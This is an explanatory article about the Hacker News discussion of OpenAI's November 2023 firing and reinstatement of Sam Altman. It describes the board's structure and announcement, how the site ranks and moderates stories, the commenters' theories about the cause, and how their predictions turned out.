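# The Hacker News thread on OpenAI's firing of Sam Altman

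## The announcement and the site that discussed it

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, announced that Sam Altman would no longer be its chief executive. A reader submitted the announcement to Hacker News, a site where programmers and startup founders post links and discuss them. Within about a day it was the third most upvoted submission in the site's history, and it eventually drew some 2,500 comments. Altman got his job back five days after the announcement. In the meantime, people on the site proposed many theories about what he had done and what would happen to OpenAI. In the first hours, they had little information beyond the board's short post.

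### A nonprofit in control of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019, to raise money, it set up a capped-profit subsidiary, which limited the return investors could earn. The nonprofit kept control of this subsidiary. Employees and investors owned most of the equity through a holding company, and Microsoft, which invested about $10 billion in cash and computing credits, owned a minority stake. None of these owners chose the nonprofit's directors.

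One commenter in the thread saw nothing odd in a nonprofit running a business, since plenty do, and gave Girl Scout cookies as an example. That is right about the legal form, but OpenAI was valued at around $80 billion that October, and a charity seldom controls a company that large on behalf of backers who have no vote.

The board had six members that morning. *Non-profit motives*, an article from the week after the firing, lists three co-founders (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. The board's task was to represent the interests of humanity, whereas most company boards represent the owners. Only the board could decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and it answered to nobody else. The bylaws let a majority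 of directors add or remove a director by written consent, without holding a formal meeting or warning the person concerned.

Removing Altman required four of the board's six votes, so the three independent directors needed the support of one of the co-founders. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, cast the fourth vote. Three other directors (Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd) had left before that November, and a board of nine would have needed five votes to remove him.

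OpenAI (2023) wrote in the announcement that its independent directors held no equity. Altman had said that he held none either, though at least one commenter believed he had some. So three of the four directors who removed him had no shares that could lose value, and Altman, by his own account, had no shareholder's vote to use against them. OpenAI has since replaced this arrangement. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the board's chair, announced a simpler structure in which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the for-profit company and holds equity in it worth about $130 billion.

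### The board's post

The post was titled "OpenAI announces leadership transition". In it, the board wrote that Altman "will depart" and later referred to his "departure", but never wrote that it had fired him. The Hacker News submission had a blunter title, "OpenAI's board has fired Sam Altman".

The announcement made its accusation in one sentence, which said that a board review had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board in carrying out its responsibilities. A lack of candor can mean withholding information as well as lying, and "consistently" suggests a pattern over some time. The claim that the board had been hindered was the closest it came to giving a reason, since outside directors depend on the chief executive to tell them what the company is doing and cannot supervise what they do not hear about.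 But the board gave no example and did not name the subject on which Altman had been less than open. The sentence could fit almost any misdeed, and readers suggested many kinds.

The phrase "deliberative review process" implies that the directors took their time and weighed evidence. They gave no dates, mentioned no outside investigator and did not say whether Altman had a chance to respond. Brockman, the board's chairman, said he had no warning, so any review went on without him.

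Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive "effective immediately" while the board began a formal search for a permanent one. Companies that part with a chief executive on good terms usually give a leaving date and a handover period, but OpenAI gave neither. The directors thanked Altman for his "many contributions" and expected a "seamless transition", but they also wrote that they no longer had confidence in his ability to lead OpenAI, which boards rarely say publicly.

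The board announced Brockman's demotion near the end of the statement. "As a part of this transition", he would step down as chairman but keep his job at the company and report to the new chief executive. The board gave no reason and did not accuse him of anything. He had also lost his board seat, but readers could tell this only from his absence from the list of four directors.

Much of the rest of the announcement concerns the mission. OpenAI recalled its founding as a nonprofit, described the board's duty to preserve the principles of its charter, and said that a majority of the board was independent. Three of the four remaining directors were independent, but by the count in *Non-profit motives*, independent directors had made up exactly half of the board a few hours earlier.

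The news came out at least twenty minutes before the stock market closed at 4 p.m., since Fortune's story, Robison's *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (2023), is time-stamped 3:40 p.m. in New York. OpenAI had no listed shares, but Microsoft did, and they fell. Companies commonly hold news this important until trading has ended, which gives investors an evening to take it in. The timing suggested an emergency to some readers and a board that had not considered the market to others, and the post supports either reading.

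### How Hacker News works

Y Combinator, a firm that invests in early-stage startups, owns and funds Hacker News. Readers submit links and upvote one another's submissions, and the front page changes throughout the day. According to the site's FAQ, the basic ranking rule divides a story's points by a power of the time since its submission, so a story sinks with age unless it keeps getting votes. The same rule ranks the comments under a story. Flags from readers, anti-abuse software, software that demotes overheated discussions, weightings for particular accounts or websites, and moderators also affect a story's rank.

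Readers flag a story when they think it does not belong on the site. The chief moderator, who posts as dang, once explained that the flag link appears only for readers with at least 31 points of "karma", earned mainly from other people's upvotes. Each flag counts against the story's rank. If a story gets enough flags, the software "kills" it, which closes it to new comments and hides it from everyone who has not chosen to see dead posts.

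Popular stories can therefore drop suddenly. In *How Hacker News stays interesting* (2019), a blogger describes how his post about his parents' belief in a flat Earth stayed at the top for about an hour and then fell to 26th place. He suspected a conspiracy and wrote to the moderators, who quickly replied that a moderator had penalized the post, the detector for overheated discussions had then gone off, and readers had also flagged it.

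An older analysis, *How ranking works* (2013), tried to work out how that detector worked. The site's published code multiplied the score of any story with more comments than votes by (votes/comments)². The analysis found that in practice the penalty began at 40 comments, and suggested that the exponent was 3. Under that rule, a story with 100 votes and 200 comments keeps a quarter of its score, or an eighth if the exponent is 3, and drops off the front page at once. The rule may well have changed since. The moderators keep the details secret because, in dang's words, the anti-abuse measures "would stop working if people knew about them".

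### Altman's place on the site

Altman was president of Y Combinator, which owns Hacker News, from 2014 to 2019. In *An Update on Hacker News*, Altman (2014) thanked readers for six months of downvoting and flagging and reported that traffic had risen by about 30% over the same period, which he credited mainly to better comments. The site now required fewer flags to kill an inappropriate comment and had begun to show which posts had been killed by flags. It had also briefly killed any comment with enough downvotes, but dropped this experiment after many users objected that it punished unpopular opinions too harshly.

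Some of those who commented on Altman's firing had met him, or had taken Y Combinator's money while he ran it. One user called Hacker News the water cooler of the startup world and described the discussion as office gossip. The same user guessed that most of the site's highest-scoring members had some tie to Y Combinator, though nobody gave figures to support this. Many others cared because they built products on OpenAI's models and did not know whether a new chief executive would keep selling access to them.

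The connection raises a worry about bias in the moderation. The moderators say their policy is to moderate "less, not more" when Y Combinator or one of its startups is the topic, and that their team is editorially independent of the firm. The thread does contain plenty of open hostility to Altman, which would be hard to explain if anyone had been removing it.

### The load on the server

Hacker News in 2023 ran as a single process on a single processor core, and the thread nearly overwhelmed it. Dang posted a notice that "our poor single-core server process has smoke coming out its ears". He first asked readers to log out, which made pages load faster and reduced the strain on the server. He later asked them to open the site in a private browser window instead, so that nobody would have to log back in. He had also cut the number of comments on each page, so readers had to keep clicking "More"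 to see the whole discussion.

One commenter reported that the thread had disappeared from the front pages and then returned with almost 3,500 points. The cause is unknown, but it could have been flags, a moderator, the detector, or a fault in the struggling server. The 2013 version of the detector was probably not responsible, at least by the end of the absence, because the thread by then had more points than its final number of comments.

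The site's software has changed since. Hacker News runs on Arc, a programming language created by Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham. Arc used to run on another language, Racket, which was too slow for very long discussions. By September 2024 the moderators had moved it to a version of Common Lisp, which is faster. Lisp Journey's *Hacker News now runs on top of Common Lisp* collects dang's remarks on the move, including a 2022 promise that the new version would "easily let HN run on multiple cores". The site is now faster, but it is less clear whether it uses multiple cores. Long threads appear on one page again, so a discussion like this one would no longer need splitting. The site can still fail, and in early 2026 a slowdown ended with the new process running out of memory.

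### Points, comments and rank

About a day after the firing, the post had 5,341 points, which made it the third most upvoted ever. A reader, soneca, asked in *Why is OpenAI firing Sam Altman such a big deal?* why it had overtaken the announcement of Steve Jobs's death in 2011, now in fourth place. Readers flagged soneca's question too, although it had 129 points.

Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*, a table of how OpenAI's posts have fared on the site, gives later totals of 5,710 points and 2,530 comments. The launch of GPT-4 that March, the biggest product launch of the year, had received 4,091 points and 2,507 comments, so the firing drew about 40% more points but almost the same number of comments. The slow server may have reduced the number of comments, and some of the discussion took place in other threads. On Slashdot, a similar but older site, *Sam Altman fired as CEO of OpenAI* shows 62 comments.

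The firing announcement still ranks first among the company posts that Plushcap tracks, in a list that runs into 2026. OpenAI's post about its video model Sora is third, with 3,647 points. The list includes only companies' own posts, not news stories or personal blogs, so it doesn't show where the announcement now ranks on Hacker News as a whole.

Raw points favour recent stories, because the site has more voters than it used to. One user who replied to soneca worked out a correction:

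- The post on Jobs's death had 4,338 points.
- The average front-page story had 62.68 points in the week he died and 145.54 in the week of Altman's firing.
- Dividing the second average by the first gives a factor of about 2.32.
- Multiplying Jobs's 4,338 points by the unrounded factor gives about 10,073 in the terms of 2023.

On this measure the Altman post had a little over half the Jobs post's score, and only 57% even with its final 5,710 points. The method is rough because it assumes that a larger readership raises the scores of record-breaking and ordinary stories in the same proportion, and because each weekly average presumably includes the story being compared. The Jobs post's unadjusted score is fairly reliable, since The Daily Dot listed it in first place with 4,261 points in about 2013 and it has barely changed since. Soneca accepted that scores had inflated but still wanted to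 know why the firing had beaten nearly every other story, including recent ones that needed no correction.

Several answers cited surprise. People knew Jobs was ill, whereas OpenAI was having an extraordinary year and nobody outside the company had seen any sign of trouble. One reply also cited the announcement's harsh wording, its release during market hours, and a little-known split within the company over the dangers of AI. Others pointed out that people speculate about unexplained events, which makes threads longer.

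A stored copy of the thread preserves nearly a million characters of those guesses, but without most of the usernames, posting times and vote counts. Readers therefore can't tell how many people agreed with a comment. The order of the comments is a poor guide to which came first, because Hacker News sorts them by score as well as by age. Comments that users deleted are missing. The site normally closes threads after two weeks, so the comments should date from no later than the start of December 2023.

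## What commenters thought Altman had done

Most commenters assumed that Altman had done something terrible, because OpenAI's directors had accused him of a lack of candor and removed him the same day. Companies usually part with a chief executive more politely. Even a board that is glad to see him go will thank him and say that he wants more time with his family, and he often stays on for a year as an adviser with little to do. One commenter, who claimed to have been a technology executive for many years, thought that by the standards of corporate press releases the board had all but accused Altman of cannibalism.

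Some commenters also argued that the directors must have had proof, because falsely calling someone dishonest risks a lawsuit and they could have safely used a vague phrase about differing visions instead. This is a fair reason to think the directors were confident of their facts, but they could have had excellent proof of only a small lie.

A few people doubted that Altman had done one terrible thing. One argument was that he had run OpenAI for years and had no voting shares, so directors who had slowly lost patience with him could dismiss him over something minor. Another commenter first suspected a hidden financial stake, but later decided that there might be no single damning act, only an accumulation of "curious" and opaque decisions.

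Commenters also argued about whether the firing was sudden. One argument was that the board had chosen the Friday before Thanksgiving week, when bad news gets less attention, and so could not have been facing an emergency. One person countered that a firing on a working day has a one in five chance of falling on a Friday, and that a board with a plan would have waited half an hour for the stock market to close.

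Commenters could test their theories against a few facts, and most of the theories below conflicted with at least one of them. The board had promoted Murati, the chief technology officer, so she was presumably not implicated. Altman could hardly have hidden technical matters from a board that included Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three independent directors held no equity, so they would not gain from a higher share price.

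### A deal behind the board's back

Many commenters suspected a secret deal with Microsoft. One argued that the board would have described a personal scandal differently, and that only a major decision made behind its back and against OpenAI's charter would justify the language it used. The commenter bet that Altman had pursued a sale to Microsoft. Others looked for clues in DevDay, OpenAI's first developer conference, on November 6. When Altman asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, about the partnership on stage, Nadella laughed and took a few seconds to answer.

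The main objection was that Altman had no power to sell the company. One commenter pointed out that Microsoft owned 49% of the capped-profit subsidiary and could not buy more without the consent of the nonprofit's board. Another explained that selling a nonprofit's business would not make its managers rich, because the money has to stay in charitable hands, as it does when a Catholic diocese sells a hospital to a for-profit buyer. A third thought that an unauthorised deal would have made the directors angry, "but not this mad".

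Some commenters reversed the theory and speculated that Microsoft had arranged Altman's removal because he stood in the way of a takeover, or that he had turned down an enormous offer without telling the directors. A Microsoft plot became harder to believe after Axios reported that the firing had blindsided Microsoft.

A string of near-identical comments, probably by one person, suggested that a secret contract with the military or an intelligence agency had kept Altman from being candid. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had publicly called Altman a hero within hours of the firing, and the commenter took this as a sign that Schmidt knew the reason and approved of it. Others replied that the Pentagon publishes its contracts, that OpenAI would have to account for the revenue, and that Google's work on drone footage for the Pentagon had become public. The theory was hard to refute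 because secrecy would also explain the lack of evidence. When somebody linked to a prediction market on the cause of the firing, one reader said that betting on "Military" was almost pointless because the public would probably never find out.

### Losses, shortages and leaks

Some commenters suspected that OpenAI had hidden losses. Two days before the firing, it had stopped taking new subscribers for ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month service, and they argued that a company that made money on each subscriber would add servers and keep selling. OpenAI had handled heavy demand before by cutting the number of GPT-4 messages each subscriber could send, but this time it had not changed the limit. It had also just emailed customers who paid for its API, the interface that lets other software use its models, telling them to pay in advance. If OpenAI lost money on every user, the rush of sign-ups after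 DevDay could have caused a shortfall that the board didn't know about. One commenter compared Altman to a technology chief who badly underestimates the cloud computing bill and then has to present it to the directors.

Each of these clues had a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI may have been unable to get enough chips. Prepayment protects customers from a faulty script that runs up a bill a hundred times larger than expected, and spares the company angry calls. OpenAI had also just cut its prices, which a firm short of cash would avoid, and investors were eager to fund it. Several people asked how Altman could have hidden the losses when others at the company also saw the accounts.

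In another theory, which involved no deception, Altman had decided to look for computing power elsewhere because OpenAI needed more chips than it could pay for and Microsoft's share could not go above 49%. That would explain his departure, but not why the board accused him of a lack of candor.

One much-discussed comment placed the pause in sign-ups in a timeline. After DevDay, Microsoft had briefly blocked its own employees from using ChatGPT, citing security, and ChatGPT had had a long outage that OpenAI attributed to a flood of hostile traffic. OpenAI then paused sign-ups, and two days later it fired Altman. The commenter guessed that OpenAI had rushed out its new features, that the features had leaked customers' data, and that Altman had covered it up. Something similar had happened in March, when a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations.

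Microsoft had already said that it turned on the block by accident during a test, and a commenter who worked there added that the rule against using ChatGPT for work was at least a year old. Murati's promotion also counted against the theory, because a technology chief shares the blame for a security failure. One commenter replied that it would be odd to make "the arsonist the temporary executive". The theory's author answered that Murati might have disagreed with the launch and gone to the board after Altman overruled her, though nobody had any evidence for this.

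### Altman's own money

Altman's statement that he held no equity in OpenAI made some commenters more suspicious of him. According to OpenAI's web page on its structure, his only interest was indirect, through a Y Combinator fund that had made a small investment before he joined full-time. They doubted that the head of such a valuable company had nothing else to gain, and wondered whether he had a side arrangement that the board had just discovered.

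The most elaborate version came from *All-In*, a podcast by technology investors, which some commenters had heard months earlier. Its hosts suggested that Altman controlled OpenAI's nonprofit. Once OpenAI's investors had all received their capped returns, everything left would belong to the nonprofit, so whoever controlled it would in effect own a company that might be worth a trillion dollars. The firing is strong evidence against this idea, because the nonprofit's board could not have fired a man who controlled the nonprofit.

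Others pointed to his outside ventures, especially Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project he had co-founded. Worldcoin scanned people's irises to give them a digital proof that they were human. Such a proof becomes more valuable as AI makes it harder to tell people from machines online, so Altman could profit from a problem that OpenAI was helping to create. But this conflict of interest was public, and the directors must have known about it. To explain the firing, commenters had to suppose that he had also hidden something, such as using OpenAI's chips for Worldcoin, doing favours for Y Combinator's startups or owning Microsoft shares.

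Some asked why a man who was already rich would take such a risk. Another commenter said it made sense for Altman to have no shares, because shares may align a chief executive with the owners of an ordinary company but could tempt the head of a nonprofit away from its mission.

### The training data

OpenAI was facing lawsuits over the text it had used to train its models, and several commenters guessed that Altman had misled the board about it. One theory was that he had assured the directors the data contained no copyrighted material, and another was that he had a team deliberately adding books and films. Others speculated that the data included confidential medical records, or that OpenAI had breached European privacy law and would face heavy fines. A more intricate theory involved OpenAI's promise to cover its customers' legal costs in copyright cases. It suggested that Altman might be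 personally exposed to such suits and had created insurance for himself without telling the board.

These guesses would explain the haste and the legalistic wording. But OpenAI was already known to train on copyrighted work, and its competitors did the same. Murati and Sutskever would have known far more about the data than Altman, yet Murati was promoted and Sutskever kept his board seat. A concealed breach of some specific law was still possible, but that would be true of almost any company.

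### A hidden breakthrough

The day before OpenAI fired him, Altman spoke on a panel at the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco. He said that four times in OpenAI's history, most recently in the last couple of weeks, he had been in the room when "we" had "pushed the veil of ignorance back and the frontier of discovery forward". Commenters who found the clip wondered whether OpenAI had built AGI, or something close to it, and whether Altman had kept this from the board.

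Commenters who suspected Altman of playing down a breakthrough could point to OpenAI's deal with Microsoft as a motive. Microsoft's licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and the board decided when OpenAI had reached AGI. Declaring AGI would therefore cut OpenAI's largest backer off from the company's most valuable work. If Altman had played down a breakthrough to keep Microsoft happy, directors who found out late would have had a serious grievance.

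Sutskever's seat on the board again made it hard to believe that Altman was fired over an AGI breakthrough, because OpenAI's chief scientist would have known about it before Altman did. Building AGI was also the organisation's stated aim, so achieving it would have been a strange reason to fire him. The commenter who had posted the quotation conceded that the story sounded "too much like a movie script". Others cited a recent interview in which Altman had said that OpenAI still needed another breakthrough to reach AGI. A reader who had worked at a secretive technology company was not persuaded, saying that people there say "we need" something precisely when they already have it and do not want to reveal it.

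Some commenters thought Altman had exaggerated what OpenAI could do. A self-described AGI researcher argued that he had sold investors on a technology that OpenAI did not know how to build, and that the board had finally caught him. Others replied that a wrong forecast is not a lie, and that the scientists on the board would have been the hardest people for him to fool. Many of the thread's jokes were also on this subject, including several in which ChatGPT advised the directors to fire him.

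### Growth against the mission

A reply in soneca's companion thread summarised the speculation as two theories. The first was that Altman had hidden AGI from the board or pushed development so fast that he scared the directors. The second was that he had commercialised OpenAI against the directors' wishes and the terms of the charter.

The second camp relied mainly on the announcement, which devoted so much space to the nonprofit's mission that these commenters thought the mission explained the firing. At DevDay, OpenAI had launched customised chatbots called GPTs and announced a store that would share revenue with their makers. Readers also looked up the directors. One had signed a set of principles for safe AI. Another, Toner, had co-written an article that June disputing Altman's warning that regulation would let China overtake the United States. Directors with those views and no shares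 might well object to how quickly Altman was moving.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made a similar case in posts that commenters copied into the thread. He thought OpenAI had always been an uneasy union of researchers, who leaned towards the nonprofit ideal, and business operators, and that this tension had already driven out the founders of Anthropic, a rival AI company. He thought the DevDay keynote had made the mismatch between the mission and the business impossible to ignore. One reader dismissed this as an after-the-fact excuse for a power grab, and added that Anthropic had released its own chatbot as fast as it could.

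The usual objection to the theory that Altman was fired over strategy was that boards do not accuse people of lying because of a strategic disagreement. Defenders reasonably answered that he could have pursued growth and hidden it from the directors, so both the disagreement and the dishonesty could be real, but they could not name anything he had concealed. An alleged insider on Reddit wrote that engineers had raised safety concerns about rushed launches, that Altman had ignored them, and that the store had "crossed a line". Readers could not check who had written this, and one said the account would be believable if Altman had been leaving in a few months with a proper handover.

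Commenters in this camp disagreed about what the board wanted. Some expected more caution. Others thought the directors objected to OpenAI's secrecy and might now publish its models. One took "not consistently candid" to mean that Altman had not been open enough with the public about OpenAI's research.

### A personal scandal, and what Brockman's loyalty proved

A scandal in Altman's private life would also have explained the speed of the firing. Some commenters cited his sister's public allegations against him, which he denies, and others doubted that the allegations were related.

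Commenters had no evidence about the cause, so they looked for clues in how Altman's friends behaved. Ron Conway, a well-known startup investor, quickly called the firing a "Board coup" and compared it to Steve Jobs's removal at Apple in 1985. Some reasoned that he would surely have kept quiet if there were any chance of fraud or sexual misconduct coming out. Others replied that prominent investors are often publicly wrong and seldom face consequences.

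Several commenters treated Brockman's resignation as strong evidence against a scandal. The board had kept him on as an employee, but he resigned later that day. They reasoned that Brockman had worked beside Altman for years and was likely to know what he had done, or to find out soon. If it was disgraceful, the public would hear about it within days, and anyone who had left in solidarity would look like an accomplice. Brockman could have avoided this by keeping his job and saying nothing. Since he left anyway, he probably expected no such news, which made a power struggle more likely. One commenter had been nearly certain that a scandal was coming but dropped the idea when Brockman resigned. Another asked why the board would have moved against Altman's ally at all if only Altman had done something wrong.

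The objections were good ones:

- People often stand by friends who have done terrible things, out of loyalty or because they do not believe the accusation.
- The resignation was not entirely voluntary. The board had just removed Brockman as chairman, and he had reason to leave whatever Altman had done.
- Brockman might have known about a scandal and thought that it did not justify a firing. In that case he would have behaved in exactly the same way.

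His statement that evening weakened the argument further. He wrote that he and Altman were "still trying to figure out exactly what happened". If that was true, he did not know what the board had found, so his loyalty could show only that he trusted Altman. The resignation made a scandal somewhat less likely, because some people in his position would have stayed to protect themselves, but it could not rule one out.

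### Brockman's account and the first reports of a split

The same statement gave the thread its first detailed account of the day. On Thursday night Sutskever texted Altman asking to talk at noon on Friday. Altman joined a video call and found the whole board there except Brockman. Sutskever told him he was fired and that the news would go out very soon. At 12:19 p.m. Sutskever texted Brockman asking for a quick call, and four minutes later sent a link. On that call Brockman was told that he had lost his board seat, that he was "vital to the company" and would keep his role, and that Altman had been fired. OpenAI published its announcement at about the same time. The managers found out shortly afterwards, except for Murati, who had known since the night before.

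One reader was shocked that the directors had not given Altman a chance to defend himself. Brockman's account also showed that they had made up their minds by Thursday night, before they spoke to him, and it made Sutskever's part in the decision clearer. Some commenters had suggested that the three independent directors might have acted without Sutskever, because of a rule that only directors without a financial stake could vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. But Brockman described Sutskever arranging both calls and delivering the news himself.

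Press reports soon suggested a motive for this. The technology journalist Kara Swisher cited a "misalignment" between OpenAI's profit and nonprofit adherents, then reported that DevDay and the store had been "pushing too fast". The San Francisco Standard quoted an unnamed source on a "cultural clash" between Altman and Brockman on the commercial side and Sutskever and his allies on the side of the original mission. According to The Information, Sutskever rejected the word "coup" and called the firing "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit".

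Opinion in the thread moved the same way. One commenter, who thought the theory about Altman's sister had never made sense, wrote the next day that the affair looked more and more like a disagreement over direction "turned sloppy boardroom coup". Another, who had listed five possible causes, including a secret breakthrough and trouble with world leaders, later wrote that the cause was the fifth, "something mundane", or a loose reading of the first.

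Other commenters were not persuaded by the reports, which relied on unnamed sources or on Sutskever, who had good reason to describe his own vote as a matter of duty. One thought the new chatbots too underwhelming to justify "such a dramatic purge" and assumed there was a deeper rift. Another suspected a personal feud that the participants had presented as a dispute about AI safety.

Three senior researchers also resigned, which prompted more speculation in another Hacker News discussion. The commenter mirzap blamed Adam D'Angelo, on the grounds that he had once pushed out his co-founder at Quora. Another commenter suggested that Altman had "shielded" certain lines of research and that the researchers were leaving because they had lost their protector. Someone pointed out in reply that nobody knew whether the three were following Altman or just getting away from the drama.

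## What commenters expected next, and what happened

Commenters guessed at the cause of the firing and argued about whether the directors had acted properly and what would happen to Altman, his colleagues and OpenAI. They could check most of their predictions within five days, but a few took two or three years to resolve.

### Whether the board had acted properly

Commenters who defended the directors based their argument on OpenAI's legal structure. A nonprofit's board owes its duty to the mission, and one commenter pointed out that everyone who worked for or invested in the capped-profit subsidiary had to accept in writing that it had no obligation to make a profit. Another argued that if Altman was hindering the mission, the outcome was "a feature not a bug", because the directors were there to do exactly what they did.

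A third commenter had no complaint about OpenAI under Altman but asked when the board should have stepped in, if not then. The commenter argued that in ten years the people with the power to object would probably have left, and that OpenAI might have forgotten its purpose, as Google had forgotten its promise not to be evil.

Some thought OpenAI could do without Altman's commercial drive. Microsoft was already paying for the research in exchange for the right to sell the results, so OpenAI could leave the products to Microsoft and concentrate on the science. These commenters thought a chief executive who pushed products at the mission's expense was doing needless harm. Others answered that training models cost enormous sums, that even a nonprofit has to bring in more than it spends, and that Altman's structure had been a sensible compromise.

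Critics called the directors inexperienced and "non-techies", and one concluded that a company should never give much power to "laymen" who know nothing of its daily work. Another compared the result to putting Greenpeace in charge of nuclear power. These labels hardly fit Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, or D'Angelo and McCauley, who were technology entrepreneurs. Another critic accepted Sutskever's expertise but objected that he had let ideology overrule pragmatism.

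The critics had better evidence on how the board had treated OpenAI's partners. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had not known the firing was coming. In the separate discussion where mirzap blamed D'Angelo, another user wrote that Microsoft now looked foolish because it had praised OpenAI's leadership that week at its biggest conference of the year.

One of Altman's admirers thought only something outrageous or illegal could justify firing the person behind such a success. The same commenter compared him to Travis Kalanick, whom investors had forced out of Uber, the taxi company he co-founded. Someone replied that the commenter's description of Kalanick's departure was "egregiously generous".

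Defenders mostly discussed the board's right to fire Altman, while critics discussed its judgment and manners. The directors could have had the right to remove him and still have done it badly. The law firm that later reviewed the firing took roughly this position. *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* quotes the firm's finding that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" but had given key stakeholders no advance notice.

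### Conway's comparison with Apple

Commenters disagreed about how seriously to take Ron Conway, who compared this "coup" to Steve Jobs's removal at Apple without giving reasons. One reader suggested that confidentiality could not explain the lack of reasons, since anyone barred from sharing the facts would also be barred from sharing a conclusion based on them. Others replied that Conway knew everybody in the industry, so his opinion was more interesting than the same words from a stranger. A third group thought he was biased, because an investor would naturally side with Altman in a dispute between growth and the mission.

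Few commenters examined the comparison to Steve Jobs's ouster from Apple, which is loose. Jobs was Apple's chairman in 1985, and the board backed its chief executive, John Sculley, against him. Unlike OpenAI's directors, Apple's answered to shareholders. The word "coup" fits the secrecy and speed of the firing, but it also suggests that the directors seized a power they did not have, when OpenAI's bylaws plainly gave them the power to fire Altman.

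### Support for Altman

One commenter was "very surprised" to see so much support for Altman in the thread. Readers of the site had criticised him over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, his testimony to Congress and Worldcoin, but the commenter complained that he was now "the messiah that was wronged".

Some commenters supported Altman from personal experience. One said that Altman had gone out of his way to help when they arrived in Silicon Valley on a student visa with few connections and an odd idea for a startup. Another said they had seen Altman help many people when he had nothing to gain. A sceptic replied that you don't really know a person until you have had a conflict of interest with them and settled it fairly.

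Others were grateful for ChatGPT, which they used every day, and feared that OpenAI would become another slow technology company without Altman. Many commenters still called him slimy or a con man. His critics and admirers may have been different people, and the firing may have given the admirers a reason to write.

### A rival company

Many commenters expected Altman and Brockman to start a competitor. One called them "a formidable duo" but was not sure they would want to compete. Sceptics thought two people would not be enough, and that Altman could raise money but would struggle to find researchers and chips. One sceptic put the chance at 10%.

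The most accurate guess came from a commenter who thought Altman had left because OpenAI could not get enough computing power. The commenter expected him to go "somewhere closer to a GPU source" (GPUs are the chips used to train AI). He might found a company that traded its shares for time on a cloud provider's machines, or work for the provider. On November 20, Microsoft, one of the largest cloud providers, announced that Altman would lead its new AI research team. Brockman and the three researchers who had resigned on the first night were to join him.

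A user in the discussion with mirzap had also asked whether Microsoft could hire Altman and the people who had left with him, and give them computing power. The user thought this would be less work than repairing OpenAI. Someone objected that Altman would do better to found his own company, raise a lot of money and hire OpenAI's staff himself.

Altman did neither, because he returned to OpenAI two days later. But Microsoft's offer would have given him chips immediately, and most of OpenAI's researchers soon threatened to join him, so the sceptics were wrong about both obstacles.

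### Whom the staff would follow

Commenters disagreed about whether OpenAI's employees would follow Altman or stay with Sutskever. One thought the entire technical staff would leave if Altman, Brockman and Sutskever announced a company together, but this assumed the three were still united. In the discussion with mirzap, a user wrote that Altman could lure away OpenAI's talent "in a blink". Another commenter expected researchers to stay because they had come to OpenAI for scientists such as Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy, not for Altman or Brockman. Someone replied, pointing out that some of the best engineers had already left. They were Brockman, research director Jakub Pachocki, and Szymon Sidor, who believed that engineering was the more important part of the work.

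On Sunday, November 19, Altman was at OpenAI's offices negotiating his return, and Murati, the interim chief executive, wanted to rehire him and Brockman. That night, Fortune (2023) reported, Sutskever told the staff that Altman would not be coming back and that Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming site Twitch, would take over as interim chief executive. Dozens of employees announced they were resigning. By the next day, about 745 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors stepped down.

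Sutskever signed it too, and publicly apologised for his part in the firing. The prediction that talent would stay with him failed because almost nobody took his side, and he then abandoned it himself. According to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article based on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, Murati signed first, though she had earlier complained to the board about Altman's management.

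The many signatures on the letter are weaker evidence of loyalty than they seem. Signing carried little risk once most colleagues had signed, and refusing could have been awkward if Altman came back. Many employees also had money at stake in a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and The Information reported that the firing had endangered the sale.

Nobody had to carry out the threat to move to Microsoft. Altman and Taylor told employees in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that "we didn't lose a single employee". The commenters who expected the staff to side with Altman were right, but nobody can say how many employees would have moved.

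### Altman's return

The best forecast of the outcome appeared in the other discussion, where mirzap wrote, "I predict the board will be fired, and Sam and the team will return". Several people asked who could fire the board of a nonprofit. The answer was "They resign under public pressure, I guess?"

Another user guaranteed that Microsoft was really in charge and that the board and Sutskever would be "gone within a month". Others replied that Microsoft had no board seats and no vote. They were right, and the other investors and the staff could not vote the directors out either. But together with Microsoft, they could leave the directors in control of a company with no employees. Microsoft's Satya Nadella mediated the talks, and by November 22, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats.

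The directors won some concessions in return. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct. OpenAI announced his formal reinstatement on November 29. Fortune (2023) reported that it also gave Microsoft a nonvoting observer seat on the board that day.

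One commenter in the main thread joked that Altman would found a company called NeXTAI and start wearing turtlenecks, and that OpenAI would then buy the company and the board would make him interim chief executive. The joke was based on Steve Jobs, who founded NeXT after leaving Apple and became Apple's interim chief executive in 1997, after Apple bought NeXT. Altman did return to OpenAI, but after five days rather than Jobs's twelve years, and without selling it a company.

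Another commenter expected the public to forget the affair in a month and Altman to "fail forward/upward". He did come out of it stronger and rejoined the board in March 2024. The public did not forget, and lawyers were still questioning witnesses about the firing in 2026.

Murati was one of those witnesses, and she thinks OpenAI came close to collapse. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on a Bloomberg conference that June, reports her saying that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned. In the remarks it quotes, though, she said that she had realised the decision could be catastrophic and had felt she must act quickly, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not done so. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* also reports her saying that the company would have "imploded"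 without her involvement.

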